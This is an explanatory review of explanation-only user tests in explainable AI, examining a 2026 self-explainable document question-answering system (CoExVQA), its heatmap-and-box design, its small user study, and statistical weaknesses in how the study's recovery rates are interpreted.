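# Can people recover the right answer from a model's explanation alone?

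## What the test asks and the terms it uses

An explanation-only test evaluates the explanations that accompany a machine-learning model's answers. People see the explanation but not the model's answer, and try to answer the question themselves. Researchers who build explainable models run such tests to find out whether an explanation contains information that a person can use. The recovery rate is the share of trials in which people answer correctly.

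In one example, a person sees a scanned letter about a grant to a university, with the question "What is the name of the University?" A heatmap covers the page, coloured from blue to orange, with orange marking the parts that counted most for the model, including the word "Vanderbilt". A red box surrounds the place where the model located its answer. The answer itself, "Vanderbilt University", would normally follow as a line of text but is left out. A person who looks at the box and writes those two words passes the trial.

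The letter comes from *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 17 participants the letter and its answer to teach them how their system, CoExVQA, works. They later gave the participants other pages without the answers, but the participants could still see the whole document. Participants recovered the correct answer in 88% of cases where the model had been right and in 15% where it had been wrong. Indrehus and colleagues concluded that the explanations are "actionable".

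### Questions about pages

Visual question answering is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about an image. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the task in an open-ended form, in which the question can concern any part of the image, including the background, and the answer is free text, usually a few words long.

In document visual question answering, the questions are about a page instead of a picture. The standard dataset, *DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020), has 50,000 questions on 12,767 page images from an archive of tobacco, food, drug, chemical and fossil-fuel documents. Questions about one sample letter ask for a ZIP code, the date on a seal and the company whose address appears. Crowd workers wrote the questions and were told to ask only what the text on the page could answer and to copy the answer word for word. The answer is therefore a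 short string, on average about two words on a page of roughly 180. Pointing to a place on the page is a natural way to explain such an answer, but it can also reveal the answer.

People do very well on this task without help. Mathew and colleagues measured human accuracy at 94.36%, counting only exact matches. Ordinary models, which give no explanation, do almost as well. *NEXT* (2026) lists a best single-model score of 97.28 out of 100, compared with 98.11 for people.

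Those last two figures are ANLS scores, which give partial credit for near misses. ANLS (average normalised Levenshtein similarity) starts from the edit distance *d* between the model's answer and the correct one, meaning the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The score for an answer *a* against a correct answer *b* is

$$1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)},$$

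where the bars denote length in characters. A score below one half counts as zero, and the final figure is the average over all questions, often written on a scale of 0 to 1. One of the pages in Indrehus and colleagues shows the effect. The question asks for the 1987 expenses for publications; the correct answer is 10,596 and the model's was 10,646. Two of the six characters differ, so the answer earns about 0.67, where exact matching would give it nothing. The red box was in the right place on that page. The model had found the number and misread it.

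### Heatmaps, boxes and where they come from

A heatmap displays a feature attribution, a set of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the model's output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives pixels, time points and words as typical parts, and notes that image researchers often call the result a saliency map. A related form for text is the rationale, the words a model selects or writes as its reason for an answer.

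The most basic way to compute the scores in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2021) is the gradient, $s(x) = \partial f / \partial x$, which measures how much the output of the model *f* would change if each pixel of the image *x* changed slightly. Other methods cover one region at a time and record how the output changes. These methods are post-hoc, meaning that they explain a trained model without changing it. However, the maps they produce may look plausible but not match what the model used.

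A self-explainable model produces its explanation as a step on the way to its answer. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) calls such models "interpretable-by-design". For documents, one example is the system in *DocVXQA* (Souibgui, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which first learns a mask over the page and then answers from what the mask leaves visible. CoExVQA builds on that idea with two explanations in a row. A heatmap marks what is relevant to the question and guides the choice of an answer box, and the model then reads its answer from inside the box alone. Indrehus and colleagues check a box against the page by reporting its coverage, the fraction of the true answer's area that lies inside the box. Coverage doesn't penalize extra area, so a box around the entire page would score a perfect 1.

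If a model reads only from the box, its answer text must have come from that region, but a person may or may not be able to get the answer from the same region. An explanation is sufficient for a given reader if the highlighted part alone is enough for that reader to reach the answer, so any claim of sufficiency needs to state the reader. Souibgui and colleagues trained their mask to be sufficient for the model and found a problem that also matters for human readers. When they required only that the mask be small and sufficient, it tended to shrink onto the answer itself and became "a mere visual reproduction of the textual answer". This is an example of leakage, where an explanation gives the answer away without showing why it is the answer. To bring surrounding context back into the mask, they added a second model that matches questions to relevant parts of a page.

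An answer box carries the same risk, more or less by design. Someone can copy a two-word answer out of a red rectangle, but the reason for believing it is outside the box, in the letterhead or the surrounding sentence.

### Four tasks that look alike

User studies of explanations give participants different tasks, and people often quote results from one task as if they came from another. The four tasks below differ in what participants see and what counts as success.

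| Task | Model's answer | Success means giving | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question yourself | Hidden | The correct answer | The material on view is enough for a person to reach the right answer |
| Predict the model | Hidden | The model's answer, right or wrong | The person can anticipate what the model does |
| Judge the model's answer | Visible | A correct verdict on whether it is right | The person can tell the model's successes from its errors |
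| Decide with the model's help | Visible | A good final decision | The person and the model together decide well |

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish these tasks using three quantities. Each input has a true answer *Y*, a model answer *Ŷ*, and an error indicator *Z*, which is 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree. They reviewed 32 papers with human experiments and were able to match every quantitative measure of understanding to one of the three. People who answer a question themselves are trying to estimate *Y*, and so are people who decide with the model's help, though they can also see *Ŷ*. People who predict the model's answer are estimating *Ŷ*, and people who judge whether that answer is correct are estimating *Z*.

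Answering and predicting get confused because *Y* and *Ŷ* are the same string whenever the model is right, so one reply passes both tests. The correct replies differ only when the model is wrong. On the page about publication expenses, the model's answer was 10,646, so a participant who reads the box carefully and writes 10,596 has answered the question correctly but failed to predict the model.

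Experimenters who want to measure how well people predict the model therefore take precautions. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, balanced their test items by whether the model had been right, so that participants could not do well by guessing the true label. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, went further and told participants the true answer, *Y*, so that they had only the model's answer to predict. Participants looked at photographs of meals, read the actual fat content, and said whether the AI would put it above a given threshold.

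Indrehus and colleagues are inconsistent about which answer participants are meant to recover. Their protocol scores participants on the correct answer, but the caption to their results chart refers to recovering the model's answer. The difference doesn't matter for pages where the model was right, but for the others it changes what the 15% is a percentage of.

Judging an answer is a separate task, and for documents it can be much easier than finding the right one. The two tasks are equivalent for a yes-or-no question, as Chen and colleagues point out, because anyone who knows that "yes" is wrong knows the answer. On a page of 180 words, ruling out one answer still leaves many others. In one failure that Indrehus and colleagues print, the model was asked for the total on a bill. It answered $1,000.00 and drew its box around a region with no readable text. A participant can see at once that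 nothing in the box supports that figure, and still not know that the total was 262.05.

The first part of their study used this judging task, showing participants the model's answer. One of the two tasks in Kim and colleagues also does this, showing people a prediction with its explanation and asking how confident they are that the prediction is right. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) used a task between judging and predicting. Participants saw an image and a question and, before seeing any answer, guessed whether the model would get it right. In a separate task, they guessed the model's exact answer.

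Deciding with help is the closest of the four to ordinary use, and success at the others does not guarantee it. Buçinca and colleagues repeated their meal study, but this time participants had to judge the fat content themselves, with the AI's recommendation beside the photograph. People in the prediction version trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar meals, while people in the decision version trusted and preferred ones that listed ingredients, even though the similar meals helped them more in catching the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that attention is one cause, because a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can skip it. The same worry applies to an explanation-only test, since participants get nothing else from the model and so have to study the explanation.

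### Where the 2017 taxonomy puts the test

Much of this field's vocabulary comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which sorts evaluations by how close they come to real use. Application-grounded evaluation tests real people on real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but simplifies the task. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and instead computes a proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses. An explanation-only test with volunteers is human-grounded.

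They suggested three experiments for that middle level. In binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, people see an input with an explanation and must reproduce the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change for the model to produce a different one.

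"Predicting the model" is a plainer name for forward simulation. The three experiments do not include one in which people answer the question themselves. Lu and colleagues stated that their own test, based on the online guessing game Peek-a-boom, resembles none of the three. Their website uncovered a photograph a little at a time, starting with the 5% of pixels that a saliency map ranked highest, until a crowd worker could pick the right animal or dish from a set of labels. This is a reveal-only test, meaning an explanation-only test in which everything outside the highlighted part stays hidden, and people are scored against the true label. CoExVQA's participants also had to find the correct answer, but they could read the full page around the box.

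We therefore can't tell which task a study set from whether it hid the model's answer. Baer and colleagues hid it and asked people to classify time series "from the explanations alone", but their task was forward simulation. Participants first practised on 20 charts with feedback on what a simulated AI had decided, then classified 20 more without feedback. The charts were synthetic, so nobody could work out a class from prior knowledge, and answers could be judged only against the AI's label. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) writes the person's guess as a function of the input and the explanation, $\check{y} = f(\mathbf{x}, g)$, which should approximate the model's output, $\check{y} \approx \hat{y}$. In an explanation-only test, the function is the same, but the guess should match the true answer, *y*.

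Leakage, where the explanation gives away the answer, is a problem for both designs. Hase and Bansal observed that forward simulation becomes trivial when the explanation displays the model's output. This happens with LIME, a popular method that approximates a model around a single input and reports a predicted probability. They addressed the problem by explaining one set of examples and testing people on another. An explanation-only test can't use this remedy because it asks people about the same page that the explanation marks with a box.

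### What "actionable" is supposed to mean

Indrehus and colleagues mention in passing that they count explanations as actionable if they "contain sufficient information for a human to recover the correct answer". It is hard to measure whether their explanations do this while the page stays legible, since people answer most DocVQA questions correctly from the page alone. The definition is also open to dispute, because someone using a document system normally already has the model's answer on the screen and has to decide whether to rely on it.

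## The 2026 document study: system, protocol and results

The 88% and 15% figures come from a user evaluation near the end of a paper that is mostly about building a system, CoExVQA. Indrehus, Duric, Choi and Ramezani-Kebrya released the paper in May 2026, and the work formed part of a master's thesis at the University of Oslo. What participants could learn from a heatmap and a red box depends on how CoExVQA produces them and how often the box is in the right place.

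### From the page to the answer

CoExVQA extends Pix2Struct, a model that reads text from the pixels of an image without separate text-recognition software. An encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A decoder then writes text from the embeddings. *Pix2Struct* (2022) adds the question to the page image as a header, so the model takes in the question and page as one picture.

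Indrehus and colleagues add two small networks, which they call projectors. One predicts the heatmap and the other predicts the box. Suppose the question is "What is Mr. McCoy's date of birth?", which CoExVQA answered correctly with "March 22, 1921". The model first encodes the page image $x$:

$$E = \mathrm{Enc}(x).$$

$E$ contains one embedding per patch. The model also converts the words of the question into embeddings $Q$, using the decoder's own vocabulary table, so that it can compare the question with each patch. The question projector $P_Q$ then gives every patch a relevance value:

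$$\hat H_Q = P_Q(E, Q).$$

These values, once coloured, are the heatmap that people see. The model uses them to rescale the page embeddings:

$$\tilde E = E \odot \bigl(1 + \gamma(\hat H_Q)\bigr) + \beta(\hat H_Q).$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are small learned networks that turn a patch's relevance value into a multiplier and an offset for each number in its embedding. This form of scaling, known as FiLM, located answers slightly better than three simpler forms, so the researchers kept it.

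The answer projector $P_A$ takes the rescaled embeddings and the question and outputs four numbers, which fix one rectangle on the page:

$$\hat b_A = P_A(\tilde E, Q).$$

Finally, the model goes back to the original pixels, cuts out the rectangle, encodes that small image from scratch and decodes the answer:

$$\hat a = \mathrm{Dec}\bigl(\mathrm{Enc}(\mathrm{crop}(x, \hat b_A))\bigr).$$

A second version of the system masks the page instead of cropping it, blanking out everything outside the box and leaving the text inside at its original size. Cropping works much better. When the researchers supplied the true answer location, so that the model only had to read, the crop version reached an ANLS of 0.87 and the mask version 0.54. Resolution probably explains much of this gap. Pix2Struct scales each image to fill a fixed budget of patches, so a crop magnifies the text, and *Pix2Struct* reports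 that performance is "extremely sensitive" to input resolution.

### Where the training targets came from

Training minimises a weighted sum of five errors. Three concern the box (its overlap with a reference box, its centre and its size), one compares the heatmap with a reference heatmap, and one measures mistakes in the decoded text. The DocVQA dataset contains no reference boxes or heatmaps, so Indrehus and colleagues had to make both.

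To make the boxes, they ran text-recognition software over each page and searched the recognised lines for the known answer, allowing for small differences in spelling and punctuation. They checked 200 of the results by hand and found 86% acceptable. In half of the 28 failures the software had found no match, and they left such pages out of training. They also drew 300 boxes by hand, 200 of them for training, and retrained the model. ANLS rose from 0.43 to 0.48. They call this gain marginal and conclude that the quality of the boxes is not the main problem, but it is as large as the gain from switching to a version of Pix2Struct with more than four times as many parameters. Both comparisons rest on very few runs.

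The reference heatmaps came from another model, ColSmol-500M, which people use to search collections of page images. It scores how well each patch of a page matches each word of a question. The researchers kept the highest score for each patch, lowered the scores of blank areas and set the outer 7% of the page to zero to remove artefacts at the edge. They chose ColSmol over Pix2Struct's own attention, which covered the answer almost every time, because they wanted a map of the wider region relevant to the question. The highest-scoring 30% of the ColSmol map covered about 77% of the answer region on validation pages.

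CoExVQA's heatmap therefore largely imitates what a search model marks as relevant. Answer errors also shape the heatmap during training, but it is not simply a record of what CoExVQA needed to answer.

### Why only the box is a strict limit

After the model crops the page, no text outside the box reaches the decoder in readable form. If the date of birth is outside the box, the decoder can only guess it. It sometimes guesses correctly, as it did on one page where the box cut off the top of the signature "Chris".

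This guarantee depends on encoding the crop from scratch. The encoder mixes information from all over the page into each patch's embedding, so a decoder that saw only the embeddings inside the box could still pick up text from outside it. Indrehus and colleagues tried two designs of that kind, which need less computation, but neither scored above 0.38 ANLS even when given the true answer location. The stricter design requires a second pass through the encoder, which roughly doubles the running time.

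The heatmap imposes no such limit, because setting a patch's relevance to zero in the scaling formula gives $E \odot (1 + \gamma(0)) + \beta(0)$, which in general still contains $E$. A patch that looks blue can therefore still influence where the box goes. Indrehus and colleagues acknowledge that the scaling "does not enforce a strict information bottleneck".

The box also guarantees only where the model read its answer, and the model chose that place with the whole page available. On one letter from Philip Morris, the question asked for a name, and CoExVQA answered "Virginia Slims Superslims Consumer Testi", cutting off the last word. The correct answer was the company's name, at the top of the page. A viewer can see which line the wrong answer came from, but not why the model passed over the correct one. The heatmap is meant to explain that choice, but it doesn't come with the same guarantee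 as the box.

### How accurate the system is

On DocVQA, the crop version answers 34% of questions exactly right and has an ANLS of 0.43. It does much better on PFL-DocVQA, a collection of invoices, with 61% and 0.78. *Privacy-Aware Document Visual Question Answering* (2023) introduced the invoice dataset with 336,842 questions on 117,661 pages. The questions come from templates, one for each labelled field on an invoice.

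The table sets these scores beside two reference points that Souibgui and colleagues measured: Pix2Struct reading the whole page, and their own DocVXQA.

| System | DocVQA accuracy | DocVQA ANLS | PFL-DocVQA accuracy | PFL-DocVQA ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct, whole page | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| DocVXQA | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| CoExVQA, crop | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
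| CoExVQA, mask | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.63 |

The 12% improvement that Indrehus and colleagues report is the rise from 0.66 to 0.78 on invoices. On DocVQA, their system scores lower than DocVXQA, but it reads from a box that covers under 3% of the page on average, while DocVXQA left 23% visible to reach the score in the table.

Indrehus and colleagues attribute the better results on invoices to the size of that dataset, but size can't be the only reason. They also trained the larger Pix2Struct on a random fifth of the invoice training set, which is at most about 67,000 questions and so not vastly more than DocVQA has. It still scored 0.75 on invoices, against 0.48 on DocVQA. Invoices resemble one another, and the template questions are about the same few fields, which must make the right place easier to find.

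CoExVQA fails mostly at finding the right place on the page. The crop version scores an ANLS of 0.87 when given the true location, but 0.43 when it uses its own boxes. Those boxes average almost twenty times the area of the true answer, yet their mean coverage is only 0.37. Coverage is much higher on pages where the answer is right. On 4,955 validation questions, 1,968 answers were correct or nearly so (an ANLS of at least 0.75), 386 were partly right and 2,601 scored zero.

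In one training run without the penalty on box size, the boxes grew to 334 times the area of the answer. Coverage rose to 0.87, and ANLS was 0.40, barely below the best run. So the model can answer about as well from a huge box, which would explain almost nothing, and you could hardly tell the difference from the accuracy figures alone.

CoExVQA is also weak at reading documents by 2026 standards. *An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026) lists a DocVQA score of 95.3 out of 100 for Qwen3VL-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters. CoExVQA has about a third of a billion. A more relevant comparison is PreciseDoc-Reasoner, which was trained to point to places on the page as it reasons and scores 90.4 in the same paper. A model can evidently point to its evidence without losing half its score, although pointing is a looser requirement than reading from the box alone.

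### Altering the heatmap

Since the heatmap doesn't strictly limit the model, Indrehus and colleagues tested how much the model relies on it. They counted a patch as relevant if it was in the top 70% of both the predicted heatmap and ColSmol's map. While the model was running, they set the heatmap to zero at those patches, then let the model choose a box and answer. For comparison, they did the same to all the other patches. In a harsher version, they also erased the page embeddings at the chosen patches.

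| What they set to zero | Relevant patches: accuracy, ANLS | Other patches: accuracy, ANLS |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.335, 0.433 | 0.335, 0.433 |
| Heatmap values only | 0.281, 0.375 | 0.323, 0.423 |
| Heatmap values and page embeddings | 0.175, 0.254 | 0.357, 0.457 |

They also zeroed random subsets of the relevant patches. Zeroing 10% or 50% of them made little difference, and most of the damage appeared at 90%.

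From this they conclude that "the model is faithful to the question heatmap", but the experiment supports a weaker claim. Wiping the heatmap where it matters most reduces the model's accuracy by about a sixth, so the heatmap has a real effect, but the model usually reaches the same result without it. Erasing the embeddings as well reduces accuracy by about half, but that deletes the parts of the page most relevant to the question, which would lower any model's accuracy, whatever its heatmap looked like. The slight improvement after erasing the other patches must come from better boxes, because the decoder reads from fresh pixels in either case. This suggests that irrelevant parts of the page had been interfering with the model.

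### The volunteers and the judging task

Seventeen people took part in the user evaluation, an unpaid, anonymous online survey that took 15 to 30 minutes. Eleven were students, two worked in industry, one was an academic and three chose "other". One was unfamiliar with AI and four described themselves as advanced. The instructions explained the heatmap and the box in plain language, and stated that the model takes its final text from inside the box "and nothing else".

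Each participant saw twelve examples, six in each of the first two parts, for 204 evaluations in all. In both parts, the model was right on four pages and wrong on two. Participants did not know these proportions.

In Part 1, participants saw the model's answer. They said whether the explanation was sufficient to justify the answer and whether they thought the answer was correct. They also rated their confidence, the quality of the box and the relevance of the heatmap from 1 to 7. In Part 2, the answer was hidden and participants had to answer the question themselves.

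Indrehus and colleagues report rates, but readers can work out the counts. Seventeen people each saw four pages with a correct prediction and two with a wrong one, which makes 68 and 34 trials. The only counts that round to the reported rates of 0.88 and 0.15 are 60 out of 68 and 5 out of 34. These counts also match the published standard deviations of 0.32 and 0.35, since the standard deviation of replies scored 0 or 1 is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the rate. The table includes these counts, which assume that nobody skipped a question.

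| | Model right (68 trials) | Model wrong (34 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1: judged the explanation sufficient | 0.90 (61) | 0.29 (10) |
| Part 1: judged the answer correct | 0.88 (60) | 0.09 (3) |
| Part 1: mean confidence | 6.41 | 6.29 |
| Part 1: mean quality of the box | 6.19 | 2.88 |
| Part 1: mean relevance of the heatmap | 4.40 | 2.26 |
| Part 2: gave the correct answer | 0.88 (60) | 0.15 (5) |
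| Part 2: mean confidence | 6.40 | 3.35 |

In the judging task, people accepted 60 of the 68 right answers and rejected 31 of the 34 wrong ones, and they felt confident in both cases. When the model was wrong, ratings for the box fell steeply, and ratings for the heatmap also fell, but from a middling level.

Participants rated the explanation of a wrong answer sufficient ten times, but judged a wrong answer correct only three times. So in at least seven cases, a participant thought the explanation was sufficient even though they thought the answer was wrong. Perhaps they reasonably took "sufficient" to mean that the explanation made clear where the answer came from, not that it justified the answer.

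### Answering with the model's answer hidden

Part 2 is the explanation-only test. Its recovery rate on pages where the model had been right happens to equal the rate for right answers in Part 1, but the two rates come from different pages and tasks.

Participants were asked to answer "using only the visual explanations (bounding box and heatmap) and the document", so they were allowed to read the page. Indrehus and colleagues do not say how they chose the documents or decided whether a reply was correct, and their chart caption mentions "the model's answer", which makes the scoring even less clear. Their tables number the pages as examples 1 to 4 and 5 to 6, which suggests that everyone saw the same ones. If so, all 34 trials with a wrong prediction come from two documents.

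Confidence averaged 6.4 (standard deviation 1.06) when the model had been right and 3.35 (standard deviation 2.53) when it had been wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, the standard deviation for a mean of 3.35 can't exceed about 2.93, so 2.53 is close to the maximum. Many participants must therefore have answered near the bottom of the scale and a good number near the top.

At least four of the 29 incorrect replies must have come with a confidence above 4, the midpoint of the scale. Otherwise the reported spread would be impossible, even if all five correct replies came with a 7. So some people were fairly sure of a wrong answer. Indrehus and colleagues do not report confidence and correctness for each reply, so the exact number is unknown.

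### Preferences and questionnaire

In Part 3, participants said which displays they preferred. For the answer, eleven chose the red rectangle, five chose a "hard mask" that darkens everything outside that area, and one was undecided. Those who liked the rectangle said it marked the exact words and hid less of the page. For the heatmap, ten preferred the coloured version, four a version in which each patch is either on or off, and three had no preference.

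A reveal-only test would need the hard mask display, but participants only said whether they liked it and did not have to answer a question from it.

In Part 4, participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They gave the box 6.0 for helping them verify whether the answer had support and 5.71 for being where they would expect the answer to be. They gave the heatmap 3.71, slightly below neutral, for matching "where I would look to answer the question", and agreed (5.29) that it sometimes looked plausible while highlighting irrelevant regions. This fits how the researchers trained the heatmap, which shows where a search model scores the question's words as relevant. Those places need not be the ones a person checks, and someone looking for a date of birth may well go straight to the date.

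Participants were moderately positive about the explanations as a whole. They gave 4.94 to the statement that the highlighted evidence was relevant, 5.41 to overall user-friendliness and 5.47 to the statement that the explanations helped them decide when to trust an answer.

Indrehus and colleagues conclude from the evaluation that people reliably told right predictions from wrong ones. They say the recovery rates confirm that "explanations are actionable without inducing false confidence". They also conclude that the explanations support checking without encouraging blind trust.

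The first claim follows from Part 1, at least for the six pages that participants saw. The claim about false confidence is too strong, because the spread in Part 2 implies that some replies were confident and wrong. The main evidence that participants did not trust the model blindly is a single questionnaire item, on which they rated their agreement at 5.76 that they would double-check answers even when the evidence looked strong. Participants were reporting what they would do, at the end of a survey about whether to trust a model, and the survey gave them no chance to skip the check.

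## How to read the gap between correct and incorrect predictions

Participants recovered the right answer in 60 of 68 trials when the model's prediction was correct and in 5 of 34 when it was incorrect. Indrehus and colleagues infer from this gap that the explanations are actionable, but participants could have produced a gap of about the same size just by copying text from the red box.

### What copying the box would achieve

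CoExVQA reads only from the box, so it can rarely be right unless the box holds the answer. Selecting pages where the model was right therefore also selects pages where the box is in the right place. On pages where the model was wrong, the box is usually somewhere else. A participant could ignore the heatmap and the rest of the page and just copy from the box whatever fits the question, such as the only date in it. Their accuracy will then rise and fall with the model's, even though they haven't learned why the model chose that spot.

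The researchers' measurements of the boxes support the same conclusion. On 4,955 validation questions, mean coverage was 0.70 where the model's answer was right and 0.13 where it was wrong. Coverage is a share of area, so these means are not the copier's success rates. A mean of 0.70 could come from boxes that each cut off 30% of the answer, in which case the copier would often fail. It could also come from 70% of the boxes containing the whole answer and the rest missing it completely.

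Coverage can also understate how much of the answer a predicted box contains. The researchers' software drew each reference box around a whole line of text and then enlarged it slightly, but for nearly a quarter of the validation questions the answer was only part of the line. A predicted box can therefore contain the entire answer and still have coverage well below 1.

Another of their experiments allows a rough estimate of the copier's score. Given the true location of the answer, the crop version of CoExVQA read 77.6% of answers exactly right. With its own boxes it managed 33.5%. Suppose that it reads just as well whenever its own box holds the answer, and never succeeds otherwise. If $h$ is the share of questions for which the box holds the answer, then

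$$0.776\,h = 0.335, \qquad h \approx 0.43.$$

The model would misread 22.4% of these answers, or about 10% of all questions. It gets 66.5% of questions wrong, so the box would contain the answer in about 15% of its errors ($0.10/0.665 \approx 0.15$).

A perfect copier would score 100% where the model was right and 15% where it was wrong. Participants scored 88% and 15%. The exact match at 15% is a coincidence, since an estimate based on two documents isn't that precise. The assumptions are also crude, because CoExVQA's own boxes are much larger than the true ones. Reading from them is probably harder, so more of its errors may be misreadings than the estimate assumes. Still, copying alone could explain both rates.

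Indrehus and colleagues treat the link between boxes and accuracy as a strength, writing that explanation quality is "directly linked to prediction quality". They have a point, because many current models draw boxes that have little to do with their answers. But the link follows from CoExVQA's design, and the researchers had already measured it on thousands of questions without any participants. The 60 correct replies add only that people can find the answer on a page where the model could also find it.

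### Misplaced boxes and misread text

CoExVQA can be wrong because its box is in the wrong place, or because it misreads text in the right place. People can correct a misreading, such as the 10,646 on the page about publication expenses, and the test then records a correct human answer on a page where the model was wrong. Indrehus and colleagues suggest that a box that is too tight may also cut through a 7 and leave what looks like a 1. A participant who can see the rest of the page will still read a 7.

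A good explanation can raise the recovery rate on wrong predictions, sometimes to nearly the rate on right ones, so it is odd to count the low rate of 15% in the explanations' favour.

How often each error occurs depends on the model. By the estimate above, about 85% of CoExVQA's errors are location errors, and the errors on the two test pages with wrong predictions were probably of this type. If one of those pages had shown legible text that the model misread, as in the 10,646 example, around half of the 34 replies should have been correct, but only five were.

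Another model might find the right place nearly every time but sometimes misread what is there. People would then recover most answers from its boxes whether the model was right or wrong, so the gap would almost vanish, even though the boxes would be more useful than CoExVQA's.

CoExVQA's design lets users see which error occurred by comparing the model's answer with the contents of the box. If the answer is 10,646 and the box contains 10,596, the model misread the number. But this part of the study hid the model's answer, so users couldn't make that comparison.

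### Why people missed answers on a page they could read

Participants could see the whole document, but they answered correctly in five of the 34 trials where CoExVQA was wrong. At the 94.36% accuracy that Mathew and colleagues measured for people reading the plain page, they would have answered correctly in 32.

Indrehus and colleagues take the low recovery rate as a sign that the explanations did not mislead people, but the rate can't show that. Someone who trusts a misplaced box and copies the wrong text scores zero, and so does someone who sees that the box is useless and gives up. The spread of the confidence ratings suggests that both happened. If the researchers published the 29 incorrect replies, readers could count how many match text inside the box and so learn how many people followed it.

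A less flattering reading of the gap is that the explanation failed just when people needed help and kept them from using a page they could have read. A person who notices that a box is in the wrong place can look elsewhere on the page. If participants had done that successfully, recovery would have been high on wrong predictions too, and the gap would have been small. A large gap is expected when people can see only the box, but when they can also read the rest of the page, it suggests that the box is keeping them from finding the answer there.

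The two pages may have been hard for everyone. Mathew and colleagues found that human accuracy is about the same across nine types of question, while the accuracy of the models they tested varied a great deal. A person can therefore do well on a page that a model gets wrong, but these two pages could easily be exceptions, especially if they were poor scans.

The researchers have a better defence in the wording of the task. They asked participants to use "only the visual explanations" and the document, and some people may have taken "only" to mean they should not search outside the box. Those people were following instructions and would presumably read the page in ordinary use, but then the 15% is weak evidence of what happens when someone relies on the system. The 15% would also have a different meaning if the researchers scored replies against the model's answer, as one chart caption implies.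 In that case, 29 replies differed from the model's wrong answer, and some of them may have been correct.

### Three missing comparisons

To find out what the explanations contributed, the researchers would have needed other people to answer the same questions with worse explanations or none.

The most important comparison is with a page-only control, in which people answer from the plain page. The nearest available figure is the 94.36% accuracy reported by Mathew and colleagues, which suggests that explanations could add at most about six percentage points on typical DocVQA questions. Participants who had the explanations scored lower, at 88%, on pages where the model had been right, but the pages were different and the samples small, so this doesn't show that the explanations did harm. Explanations might well save time, particularly in long documents, but Indrehus and colleagues do not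 report how long each answer took.

A question-only control would show how much people can guess. Agrawal and colleagues ran one for questions about photographs, asking three people to answer each question without seeing the image. Their results show that guessing can go a long way:

| Type of question | Question only | Question and image |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 40.81% | 83.30% |
| Yes or no | 67.60% | 95.77% |
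| Number | 25.77% | 83.39% |
| Other | 21.22% | 72.67% |

People who saw only the question scored about half as well as people who also saw the picture. In a smaller test, adding a one-sentence caption raised the overall score to 57.47%. *Ask Your Neurons* (2016) also tested people without the images, on another set of image questions, and a model trained on the questions alone beat them by over nine percentage points. Presumably the model had learned which answers were common in that set.

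The answers to questions about documents are much harder to guess. Mathew and colleagues found that always giving the most common answer from the training data was right for 0.89% of test questions, and picking a random word from the page was right for 0.58%. But some of the questions on the pages that Indrehus and colleagues print are easier to guess. One asks what AMA stands for ("American Medical Association"), and another asks what greatly reduces serious risks to your health according to the Surgeon General's warning ("Quitting Smoking"). The group of right predictions has only four pages, so one such question would supply a quarter of its trials.

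The third comparison would give people a randomly placed box of the same size. CoExVQA's boxes cover less than 3% of the page on average, so a random one would rarely contain the answer. If people still answered about 90% of the questions, they would evidently be reading the page, and the box would hardly matter. If their score fell sharply, the misplaced box must be doing harm. A more demanding version would place the box around a wrong answer of the right type, such as another date on the same page. The study also showed the box and heatmap together, so it can't separate their effects.

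Some researchers have run checks of this kind with models as the readers. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, built a set of 1,897 questions about long PDF documents. They removed every question that a model could answer without any document. They kept a question only if another model could answer it from the selected evidence, and then masked each piece of evidence in turn to see whether the question could still be answered. Their check on the selected evidence shares a weakness with the user study, because the model also received screenshots of the full pages and could use the content around the evidence.

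The pages with wrong predictions don't work as a comparison group because they differ from the other pages in more than the quality of their explanations. Their questions and layout also differ, as perhaps does their legibility, and Indrehus and colleagues sorted the pages by whether the model had succeeded. They call the evaluation "qualitative", and it is a small part of a paper about a new system. That explains the missing comparison groups, but it is also a reason for a more modest conclusion.

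### Six documents

If the replies were independent, Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, would give 95% intervals of 0.78 to 0.94 for the 68 replies about correct predictions and 0.06 to 0.30 for the 34 about incorrect ones. These intervals are far apart, so chance alone seems unlikely to explain the gap.

But the replies concern only four documents and two documents, assuming that everyone saw the same pages. If the answer on one page is faint or ambiguous, all 17 participants will struggle with it together. Survey statisticians express the cost of such clustering as a design effect,

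$$D = 1 + (m-1)\,r,$$

where $m$ is the number of replies per document and $r$ is the correlation between replies about the same document. If $r$ is 0, the choice of document makes no difference, and if it is 1, everyone succeeds or fails together. Dividing the number of replies by $D$ gives the number of independent replies that would carry the same information.

Indrehus and colleagues do not report $r$. If it were 0.3, for example, $D$ would be $1 + 16 \times 0.3 = 5.8$. The 68 replies would then count as about 12 independent replies, and the 34 replies as about 6. The intervals would widen to roughly 0.60 to 0.97 and 0.02 to 0.55, so they would almost touch. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula works poorly with so few documents.

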